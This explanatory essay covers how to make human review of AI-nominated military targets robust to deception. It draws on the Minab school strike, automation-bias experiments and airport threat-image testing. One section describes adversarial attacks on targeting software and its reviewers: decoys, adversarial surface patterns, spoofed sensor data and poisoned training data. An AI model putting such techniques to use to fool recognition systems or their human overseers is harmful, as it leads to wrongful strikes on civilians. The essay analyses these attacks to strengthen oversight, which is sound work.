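# Making human review of machine-proposed targets effective against deception

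## What target review is and how deception changes it

In target review, a person examines a machine-proposed target before a commander authorises force. Armed forces now use software to search drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications for things to strike, because there is more material than the available people can look at. A person then approves each proposed target, rejects it or asks for more information. Israel has worked this way in Gaza, and the United States did so in its 2026 war against Iran. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the European think tank cep, points out that in both cases human operators formally hold the power to veto every target the software generates.

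The protection that veto gives depends on how often people use it when the machine is wrong. An enemy has good reason to look for machine errors that a person will let through.

### The path of one nomination

A nomination is a proposed target that reaches a reviewer. Suppose a drone films a vehicle under some trees. Recognition software, trained on many labelled examples, finds a shape in the frame, draws a box around it, and attaches a label and a score for how well the shape fits the label. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this automated target recognition as only one of many data feeds into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software platform for such work.

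*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches the next stages in an invented case. The system combines satellite images of concealed vehicles with intercepted conversations between enemy commanders and social media posts from civilians nearby. It then gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system matches aircraft and munitions to it. The authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh these options before anyone fires.

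*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, outlines the six-step cycle in which American doctrine places target review. The steps are setting the commander's objectives, developing targets, analyzing the available weapons, the commander's decision, the strike, and assessing the damage. Software that nominates targets operates during target development, well before the commander's decision. Unplanned targets, which doctrine calls dynamic, go through a shorter version of the cycle in much less time.

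The reviewer usually sees an image that already carries the software's box, label and score (together, the overlay), or a proposal in which the image is only one of several lines of evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such systems structure the decision before the human is involved. The reviewer can approve, refuse, or ask for more intelligence or other options, but ordinarily can't object to something the software never listed.

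### Deceiving the software, and deceiving the person

Adversarial deception is a deliberate change to objects, signals or data meant to make a recognition system err. The older form is the decoy, such as a dummy tank placed where a real one might stand, which the software labels a tank. A newer form is a pattern on a vehicle's surface that means little to a person but changes the software's label, for example from lorry to missile launcher. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes a civilian example in which researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign and an image-recognition system classified it with high confidence as a speed limit sign.

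A human driver would still have recognised the taped stop sign. ARI, citing the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany, concludes from cases like this that people must stay involved because they can recognise attacks that algorithms cannot. That is true of the tape but much less obviously true of the decoy, which is shaped like a tank and looks like one to people too. Even a careful person with a clear picture may be no better than the software at spotting it.

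Other attacks happen where the reviewer can't see them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data and corrupted training data among the ways an enemy could cause a misidentification. Küsters and Conradie add that an adversary who knows a person must approve each target can set out to deceive that person, by corrupting earlier steps in the process so that the output looks like an accurate assessment. The reviewer then follows the rules and approves a target that the enemy has in effect chosen. A reviewer who sees only the fused result has nothing independent to check it against.

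Deception can also hide real targets. If a pattern makes a tank look like a bus, the software doesn't nominate it and no reviewer sees it. Target review can only stop false nominations, and the catch rates that follow cover only those.

### What a reviewer catches, and at what price

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for work on radar and perception, offers a simple model of a reviewer. Each nomination raises some doubt, and the reviewer objects when that doubt passes a personal threshold. False nominations tend to raise more doubt than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some false targets look convincing and some real ones look odd. The catch rate is the share of false nominations the reviewer objects to, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct nominations the reviewer objects to.

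A catch rate can therefore change in two ways. A reviewer may lower the threshold for objecting, which catches more errors but also blocks more good targets. Or a better picture or better training may make errors easier to tell apart from good targets, and then the catch rate can rise without more false alarms. Deception can affect both. A good decoy makes errors harder to tell apart from good targets. A high machine score doesn't change the picture, but it makes the reviewer less willing to object.

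What a commander needs to know is how many errors get through:

errors passed = errors the machine makes × the chance that the reviewer misses an error the machine has made

If software nominates 1,000 targets and 10 are false, a reviewer who catches 80% of the false ones approves the other 2. With the same software, a reviewer who catches only 20%, because the output looked certain, approves 8.

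The second term is the conditional probability that the reviewer misses an error, given that the machine has made one, so it depends on the kinds of errors the machine is actually making. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of accidental errors but only 20% of planted ones. If an enemy adds 10 planted errors to 10 accidental ones, 10 errors get through instead of 2. A catch rate measured only on accidental errors would have predicted 4.

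Using the reviewer's average accuracy instead can be misleading, although it is easier to collect. If we assume that doubt in each group follows a bell curve, two curves centered two standard deviations apart represent a fairly capable reviewer. The table compares that reviewer, at a strict and a lenient threshold, with someone who approves everything.

| Reviewer | False nominations caught (of 10) | Correct nominations blocked (of 990) | Errors passed | Share of all decisions that are right |
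|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 8 | about 122 | 2 | 87.6% |
| Lenient threshold | 2 | about 2 | 8 | 99.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 99.0% |

When errors are rare, almost all of the average comes from correct nominations, so a person who approves every nomination without looking at the screen scores 99%. The strict reviewer stops four times as many errors as the lenient one but has the worst average in the table. He or she also blocks about 122 legitimate targets to stop 8 false ones, which every commander will see as a drawback.

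Rates of agreement between people and software have the same defect. DiNapoli quotes an Israeli military statement that the goal of the Gospel, the system that recommends targets in Gaza, is a full match between the machine's recommendation and the human identification. A full match would occur if the machine were very accurate, but also if the reviewer always deferred to it.

### Automation bias

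Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Following earlier research, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person acts on bad machine advice. Approving a false nomination is an error of commission. Distrusting the machine can also lead to errors. According to the paper, the Aegis combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the plane down. The paper also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when their automated aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for targeting,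 the two terms in the formula are linked, and better software may lower the catch rate on the errors that remain.

Their own experiment is one of the few with a military sample. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most trials, the cadet gave a first answer, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep the answer or change it. Whether the advice was correct was random.

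In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to determine the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials with AI advice (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. But the AI's advice was correct in many of those 516 trials, so cadets had no error to follow. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates after statistical adjustment were about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

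Even 8.3% isn't quite the miss rate used in the formula. It counts only switches, so it leaves out errors by cadets who misread the aircraft at first and then received wrong advice that agreed with them. The cadets also committed to an answer before they received the machine's advice, whereas a target reviewer often starts from the machine's label. The experiment doesn't provide a false alarm rate either. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' trials, but that figure covers every trial in which the cadet didn't switch after correct advice, whatever the reason.

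Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as "still undergoing testing". Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which it probably is in ordinary use. Against an adversary it is a weakness, because a system with an excellent test record on ordinary images can still fail on an object built to fool it.

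### Five safeguards, and who is asking for them

Five measures might raise the catch rate on deliberate errors, or at least reveal it:

- Inspection of raw sensor data gives the reviewer the image or signal without the software's box, label and score.
- An independent second reviewer judges the same nomination without seeing the first verdict.
- Injected test targets are known items, here false nominations, that supervisors slip into normal work to see whether the reviewer catches them.
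- Limits on workload and review speed cap the number of nominations or the length of a shift, or set a minimum time for each decision.
- Red-team exercises set people to deceive the software and its reviewers together, and count what gets past both.

Policy institutes, a human rights group and a legal scholar have recently proposed measures of these kinds, mostly about time and testing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle, and want the Pentagon to stress-test the systems on simulated military ranges. ARI asks Congress to require a minimum human decision window of 5 seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. It cites research on situational awareness, some of it on drivers of automated cars, and argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and that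 their picture keeps improving until about 7 seconds. Küsters and Conradie want the European Union to require a minimum review period and training against automation bias by law. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes furthest, calling for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until certain conditions are met, including that speed and scale stay within users' cognitive capacities. The recommendations of Rosen and Anderson-Samways, ARI and Human Rights Watch do not mention raw-data inspection, independent second reviewers or injected tests.

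DiNapoli agrees that there is a gap to fill, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, 3000.09, governs weapon systems but not software that only nominates targets. But he rejects the idea that control requires a person to recheck everything the machine examined. He argues that people can exert control when they design, test, operate and supervise a system, and that less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. This account is reasonable when nobody is interfering with the system, but it is weaker under deception, because tests before deployment cannot cover a trick that the enemy invents afterwards.

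Commanders have a serious objection to slower review, which is that it loses engagements and lives. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that people always make the final decision and that AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". ARI itself accepts that the side that observes and decides faster has a structural advantage. Küsters and Conradie concede that Western forces would bear the burden of human review while rivals such as China and Russia might not. Delay can also harm civilians. In a hypothetical case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the target prepares to move, and the only munition still within reach has a larger blast radius.

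Human Rights Watch answers that an army that shortens its own timetable cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. Küsters and Conradie add that the errors they examined, including the strike on a school in Iran, do not look like cases where urgency ruled out a proper check, though they rely largely on press reports for this. Neither argument helps much when a missile is already in flight. ARI's proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems from the 5-second rule and lets operational commanders waive it elsewhere if they notify Congress.

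## The Minab school strike: several reviews and one wrong premise

The school strike that Küsters and Conradie examined took place on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran. According to the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, which The New York Times (2026) reported in March, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American records listed the building as part of an Iranian naval base, which it had once been, and several groups reviewed the target without correcting the error. Nobody has reported any deception, but the case is relevant because a reviewer who receives a false premise is in much the same position whether an enemy planted it or an office failed to update it.

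Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites the Iranian state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International (2026) put the total at 168 in March, but in July Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gave Amnesty's figure as 156, including 120 children.

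The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times, CNN and Bloomberg. Many other outlets repeat those three, so agreement between press accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### An old label on a changed building

The school stood on land that was originally part of a base of the naval branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). A fence was built between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times also show that the watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The base was still less than 100 yards away, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The school was also easy to find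 without satellite images. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, is responsible for MIDB, the official database of installations. The database dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. The site data that the agency passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, still labeled the school building as a military target. Officers there used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

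In 2019, an analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the database from which the military builds its target lists, and the remark never reached a commander. Over the following years, people reviewed the same building several more times, and none of them updated the database. The fullest account of these events is *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times carried in June. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the department had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Kaine (2026) also asked which formal procedures exist for analysts to report a concern about a target, and for anyone to review the target afterwards.

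The 2019 remark complicates the use of catch rates as a measure. A test of that analyst on that image would have recorded a success, but the false entry stayed on the list because there was no way for the objection to reach anyone who could act on it.

The record was neglected because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. As the war approached, analysts also couldn't refresh every file, so they took mobile and higher-threat sites first, according to CNN reporting summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Fixed sites such as the compound in Minab remained largely unverified, and much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old.

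### The checks before the strike

American doctrine required Central Command to verify the old database label. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, places the likely failure in target development, the second step of the six-step cycle. At that step, officers must use all sources of intelligence to confirm what a target currently is. When DIA data is old, they should check it against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery.

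According to a longer Bloomberg reconstruction published in September and relayed by The New Indian Express, the collapse of diplomatic talks left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The Minab target still went through intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare the target files), legal advisers and commanders. Officials familiar with the investigation said confidence in the military classification remained high at each stage.

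A competent legal review can leave an error in place. A military lawyer asks whether the law permits an attack on this kind of target, given the expected harm to civilians. If the file describes a naval building, and the estimate of civilian harm assumes one too, the lawyer can apply the law correctly and still approve a strike on a school. Just Security makes this point about the Minab review and attributes the failure more to the system than to an individual.

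Imagery specialists had a better chance of catching the error. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, said that reviewers normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can send the target for analysis by software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. The weakness is that reviewers use the comparison most likely to raise doubts only when they already have some. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

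Doctrine also includes a procedure for checking the premise, called target vetting. Officials assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, go through any disagreement about what the target is, and examine new imagery. Under doctrine, the joint-force commander may order this once the command has assembled its target list, but does not have to. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets in the run-up to the war, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the June report, it is unclear whether anyone started the optional process.

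The civilian-harm team might also have stopped the strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team reportedly shrank from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said that no one on it reviewed the Minab site. Officials later refilled a handful of the lost posts to help with the Iran campaign, Straight Arrow News reports. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an AI assistant that the department also developed to speed up the work.

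According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's targeting systems carried alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date and needed rechecking, but senior commanders bypassed the alerts. The other accounts don't mention this. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders bypassed them for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike. One called the intelligence "obviously old info".

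This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account of high confidence at every step of the chain. Both could be true if so many files had alerts that an alert no longer set a file apart, which is plausible given how old much of the data was. But the press accounts don't report how many targets had an alert or whether the lawyers and imagery specialists saw the alerts.

### Why more reviewers did not help

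Adding reviewers is very effective if they miss errors independently. If each one misses 20% of false nominations, two in a row miss 4%, and four in a row miss 0.16%. But at Minab, most reviewers apparently did not have a fresh chance to notice what earlier ones had missed, because they worked from the same record.

A simple model separates the two situations. Let *s* be the share of false nominations where the common record hides the error from everyone who relies on it. Let *m* be the chance that one reviewer misses an error when the record doesn't hide it. Then, for *k* reviewers,

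chance that a false nomination gets through = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*<sup>*k*</sup>

Adding reviewers reduces only the second part, so the result never falls below *s*. The table uses invented figures, chosen so that a single reviewer always catches 80%.

| Where one reviewer's misses come from | Errors passed by 1 reviewer (per 1,000 false nominations) | By 2 reviewers | By 4 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
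| Individual lapses only | 200 | 40 | about 2 |
| Half lapses, half the shared record | 200 | 111 | 100 |
| The shared record only | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The first column is the same in every row, so a command that tests its reviewers one at a time and finds that each catches 80% can't tell whether four of them would pass 2 errors or 200. To find out, it would have to test them in sequence on errors in the data they all use.

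Minab looks closest to the bottom row, though it doesn't fit perfectly. The shared record didn't completely hide the error, since the alerts gave some reason to doubt the record and the 2019 analyst had noticed the changes. The model also leaves out any tendency of reviewers to try less hard when they know others will check.

The same thing had happened before, without any AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on old maps and wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the American strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times.

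An adversary makes *s* worse. Accidental errors end up in a shared record by chance, but an enemy who can corrupt a source that every reviewer uses has good reason to do so, because one false entry can mislead them all. Some apparently separate checks may also share a source. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. An entry that wrongly describes a school as a naval building can put the school on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list, and comparing the two lists would not reveal the mistake.

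### What might have caught the error

No one has published a rerun of the Minab review with a safeguard added, so any answer is inference from the reported facts.

Fresh imagery alone would probably not have been enough. The New York Times had reported that targeting officials were using imagery seven years out of date, which would mean pictures from about 2019. The fence and the separate entrance were there by 2016, so the old pictures probably already showed a building cut off from the base. They also date from around the time the analyst noticed the changes. New pictures would have helped a reviewer who compared them with images from before the fence, or who wasn't already sure what the building was.

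A reviewer who isn't told how the building was classified seems more promising. Asked only what the building was, such a person would have seen a separate enclosure with public entrances, painted walls and a play area. The 2019 remark suggests that even someone working with a list of possible targets could notice this evidence. But military bases have walls and sports fields too, so a reviewer with no background information would also object to some genuine targets, and the Minab reporting doesn't help estimate how many. The reviewer's objection would also need to reach the people who control the target list.

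More time might have allowed commanders to act on the alerts. But the building had remained a target through several reviews in the years before the war, when nobody was rushing to complete an opening strike, and a longer review of the same file would probably have led to the same approval. Extra time helps if people use it to collect new evidence, which can take much longer than any pause before a decision. When the intelligence agencies set out in 2017 to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, they needed more than a year for the critical information.

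A search outside the military's own data might have been the easiest remedy. Albergotti argues that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. This is convincing for Minab, because the public information was accurate and nobody was trying to falsify it. It is less convincing against an enemy who adapts, because such an enemy can alter public listings too, and a second source protects against deception only to the extent that corrupting both sources is harder than corrupting the first alone.

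### The dispute over Maven

Accounts conflict on what the software did. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder writes that Claude, the Anthropic language model used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported instead that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. None of these accounts establishes that software proposed the school. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list that American planners built up over decades. If so, Maven ranked and processed a target that people had already chosen.

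Bloomberg reported in September that officials familiar with the Pentagon investigation nevertheless included heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures. Some military personnel had reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If they relied on Maven to do this instead of checking the intelligence themselves, they made what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission. Just Security also raises the possibility that a tool absorbed the old label without checking it and made it seem better supported by analysis than it was.

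Palantir, the company behind Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officers who spoke to Albergotti in March also blamed the analysts who compile target lists and study satellite photographs, and officials told The New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti goes further and says AI would probably not have made the mistake, but this is a guess, because nobody has publicly tested the system on this case.

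Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme the system is named after, held the command responsible. He said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs.

The evidence that people introduced the bad data is much stronger than the evidence that reviewers relied too much on software. Several independent details support the first explanation, including the 2019 remark, the unlinked tool and the condition of MIDB. The evidence for overreliance depends on unnamed officials' accounts of what reviewers expected from the software, and the published reports don't show how carefully the same people would have checked without it. Both explanations could be true, because some people can create a wrong record and others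 can check it less carefully when they expect software to find the mistakes.

### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a second Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian or military use. The military has added more publicly available information to the process and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

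These changes address the right weakness because they direct attention to the premise. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a wrong label can remain there after the software flags it. The new check could also become another thing every reviewer depends on.

Neither relayed account of the changes mentions an evaluation. No published figures show how many outdated records the revised system finds, how many sound ones it flags by mistake, or how often reviewers act on its flags. The last figure matters a good deal because commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts that existed in February. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, argues in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that a military that doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.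 He adds that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

The material for such an assessment exists, but few people can see it. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because no one had ordered it. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that failures at several layers, going back years, had caused further delay. An outside officer submitted the investigation's findings to Central Command in April.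 Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers read what the service members involved had told investigators, although it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings as of 26 November.

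## Airport test images: measuring what reviewers catch

An armed force could measure how often its reviewers approve false nominations by inserting known false ones and counting how many they approve. Airports already use this method, called threat image projection (TIP), to test the people who search X-ray images of baggage. One airport has recorded more than a million such tests.

The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later* (Schwaninger and Wales) quotes a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent that people had often suggested artificial signals as a way to keep radar monitors and industrial inspectors efficient. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995) set out a plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration to test a version that used X-ray images.

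### How threat image projection works

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) studies threat image projection (TIP) at a European airport over four years. TIP software has a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. While a screener checks passengers' bags, the software picks an image at random and merges it into the X-ray of a real bag at a random position. This airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images, which showed every item from four angles. Airports usually insert images into 1% to 4% of bags, and this one did so for 2.9%, or about one bag in 34.

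A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the projection disappears and the screener must examine the image again, because nobody has cleared the real bag yet. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. If the screener doesn't press the button within a set time when an item has been projected, a message appears saying that they missed it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

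The system records every hit and miss, and the share of hits is the screener's catch rate. European Union rules require extra training for anyone whose catch rate is below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on it. Airports also hope that showing targets more often will make screeners better at finding real ones, but TIP can be a good measurement whether or not it does.

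Screeners of checked luggage often work out of sight of passengers, so their version of the test can be simpler. The system shows a complete stored image of a bag that isn't on the belt, rather than adding an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. Staff can inspect the stored images beforehand and discard bad ones, and can also include images of harmless bags.

### How many tests one person needs

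One test says little about a screener, because some projected knives are obvious and others are almost hidden. Buser and colleagues use classical test theory, a statistical model that psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires. It treats each person's observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation between people that comes from their true scores:

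reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

At a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and 30% is luck. Buser and colleagues cite 0.7 as the usual minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining.

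Their data covered 1,199,838 test events from 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. For each half-year, they randomly split each screener's events into two groups, calculated a catch rate for each group, and measured how closely the two rates agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

A longer test is more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability *r*<sub>1</sub>, a test *k* times as long has reliability

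*r*<sub>2</sub> = *k* × *r*<sub>1</sub> ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*<sub>1</sub>)

In the first half-year, a screener needed 93 events for a reliability of 0.7. For a reliability of 0.8, solving the formula for *k* gives (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.71. Multiplying 93 by 1.71 gives 159 events, the same number that Buser and colleagues report. The formula's predictions closely matched the reliabilities they measured directly, even though every TIP image is different and screeners may improve during the half-year.

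By the eighth half-year, a screener needed 189 test images to reach 0.7, about twice as many as at the start. Random error had fallen, but the differences between screeners had shrunk faster, because the average catch rate had risen and most screeners were near the top of the scale (a ceiling effect). In that half-year, 53% of the screeners saw too few test images to reach 0.7, and none saw the 728 needed for 0.9.

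Hofer and Schwaninger had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2005, judging the data from cabin baggage screening too unreliable for assessing individuals. They followed 333 cabin screeners for seven months, with a test image projected into one bag out of 50. Each screener's catch rates on odd and even days had a correlation of only 0.33, and correlations between successive periods of one to three months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The data were much more reliable for 74 screeners of checked luggage, who were tested with a harder library that combined 64 explosive devices with bags of eight levels of difficulty. Their odd-even correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

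Part of the disagreement about cabin baggage comes from a missing correction. A correlation between two halves of a record gives the reliability of only half the record, and Buser and colleagues point out that the 2005 study didn't adjust for this. With *k* = 2, the formula raises 0.33 to 0.50 and 0.58 to 0.73. The odd-even result is still poor, but the best month-by-month result now passes the usual minimum. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the library, because most of the cabin screeners seem to have reached the ceiling within weeks, before the study began.

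Scores are less reliable when they cover shorter periods. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a laboratory study of rare targets, describes a system in which operators must attend remedial training if their monthly performance falls below a standard. At the European airport, the average screener saw 345 test images in a half-year, or about 58 a month. The Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of a monthly score there at about 0.59 in the first half-year and 0.42 in the eighth. Many of the screeners sent for retraining on such a score would have fallen below the standard by chance.

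### Whether the scores predict real detections

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting projected images rather than real items. Buser and colleagues checked for this by comparing the TIP records with the results of covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those with better TIP records did better. An increase of one standard deviation in the TIP catch rate multiplied the odds of passing a covert test by 1.463, which would raise a 79% chance of finding the item to about 85%.

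The figure of 1.463 comes from the paper's table of results, while the text gives 1.481. The paper also reports its sample as 1,184 covert tests in some places and 1,194 in others, with 468 or 474 screeners. The counts by type of item add up to 1,483. The association is strong enough that small errors wouldn't remove it, but the paper still needs to explain the total of 1,483.

This result also depends on far more testing than 93 events per person. The screeners in the comparison had an average of 1,072 TIP events each, collected within six months before or after a covert test. A score based on 93 events would depend more on luck and predict less.

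An earlier study, *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018), found that a 72-trial test on a tablet predicted how well officers of the US Transportation Security Administration performed at the checkpoint. It also compared TIP results with covert-test results. According to Buser and colleagues, the two correlated at 0.31 in one analysis and not at all in a second data set, and Mitroff and his co-authors concluded that the validity of TIP was still unclear. On a 2017 poster of the study, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe disclosed that two of them co-own a company that assesses aviation security performance, which gave those two a commercial interest in the kind of test they were proposing.

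These findings may not conflict. The European screeners had about 2.5 covert tests each, and a person's record over two or three tests is mostly luck. If the American officers had similarly few, their TIP scores would have correlated only weakly with their covert-test results, even if TIP measured skill very well, and a small data set might not show the correlation at all. The larger European study is better evidence, though it covers only one airport.

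One of its less prominent results, on test difficulty, matters more for deception. The airport's quality control team graded each covert test for difficulty, and the grade had a much larger effect on success than the screener's TIP record. For a gun at the model's baseline checkpoint, the published coefficients give an average screener an 82% chance of success at the easiest grade, 61% at the middle grade and 35% at the hardest. The team reviewed its grades after it knew the outcome, which may have exaggerated the differences. Still, an enemy who can choose the difficulty will choose the hardest grade available, so an average over all grades will greatly overestimate the screener's chance of success.

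### Scoring target reviewers

Suppose a target reviewer handles 50 nominations a day and 2.9% of them are injected tests. That is 1.45 tests a day, so it takes about 64 working days to collect 93 tests. The table applies the airport's figures to this reviewer.

| Reliability wanted | Tests needed, first half-year | Working days | Tests needed, eighth half-year | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
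| 0.7 | 93 | 64 | 189 | 130 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 110 | 324 | 223 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 246 | 728 | 502 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that target reviewers differ from one another about as much as baggage screeners do, and that false nominations vary in difficulty about as much as projected weapons. Nobody has published data to check either assumption. If both are roughly right, a command needs at least five months of records on each reviewer before it can use individual scores to decide whom to retrain. It could raise the share of nominations that are tests to 10%, which would cut 64 days to 19, but reviewers would then spend about a tenth of their time on false nominations.

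A whole unit can get a score much sooner. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* injected tests, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a unit catches 80 of 100 tests, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from roughly 72% to 88%. Ten reviewers who each handle 50 nominations a day would together see 100 tests in a week. The unit's score is also closer to what a commander needs than individual scores are, because the number of errors that get through depends on how often the unit as a whole approves false nominations. The unit's score is useful even when the test can't reliably rank reviewers, since a test can measure a 95% catch rate even if every reviewer has exactly that rate.

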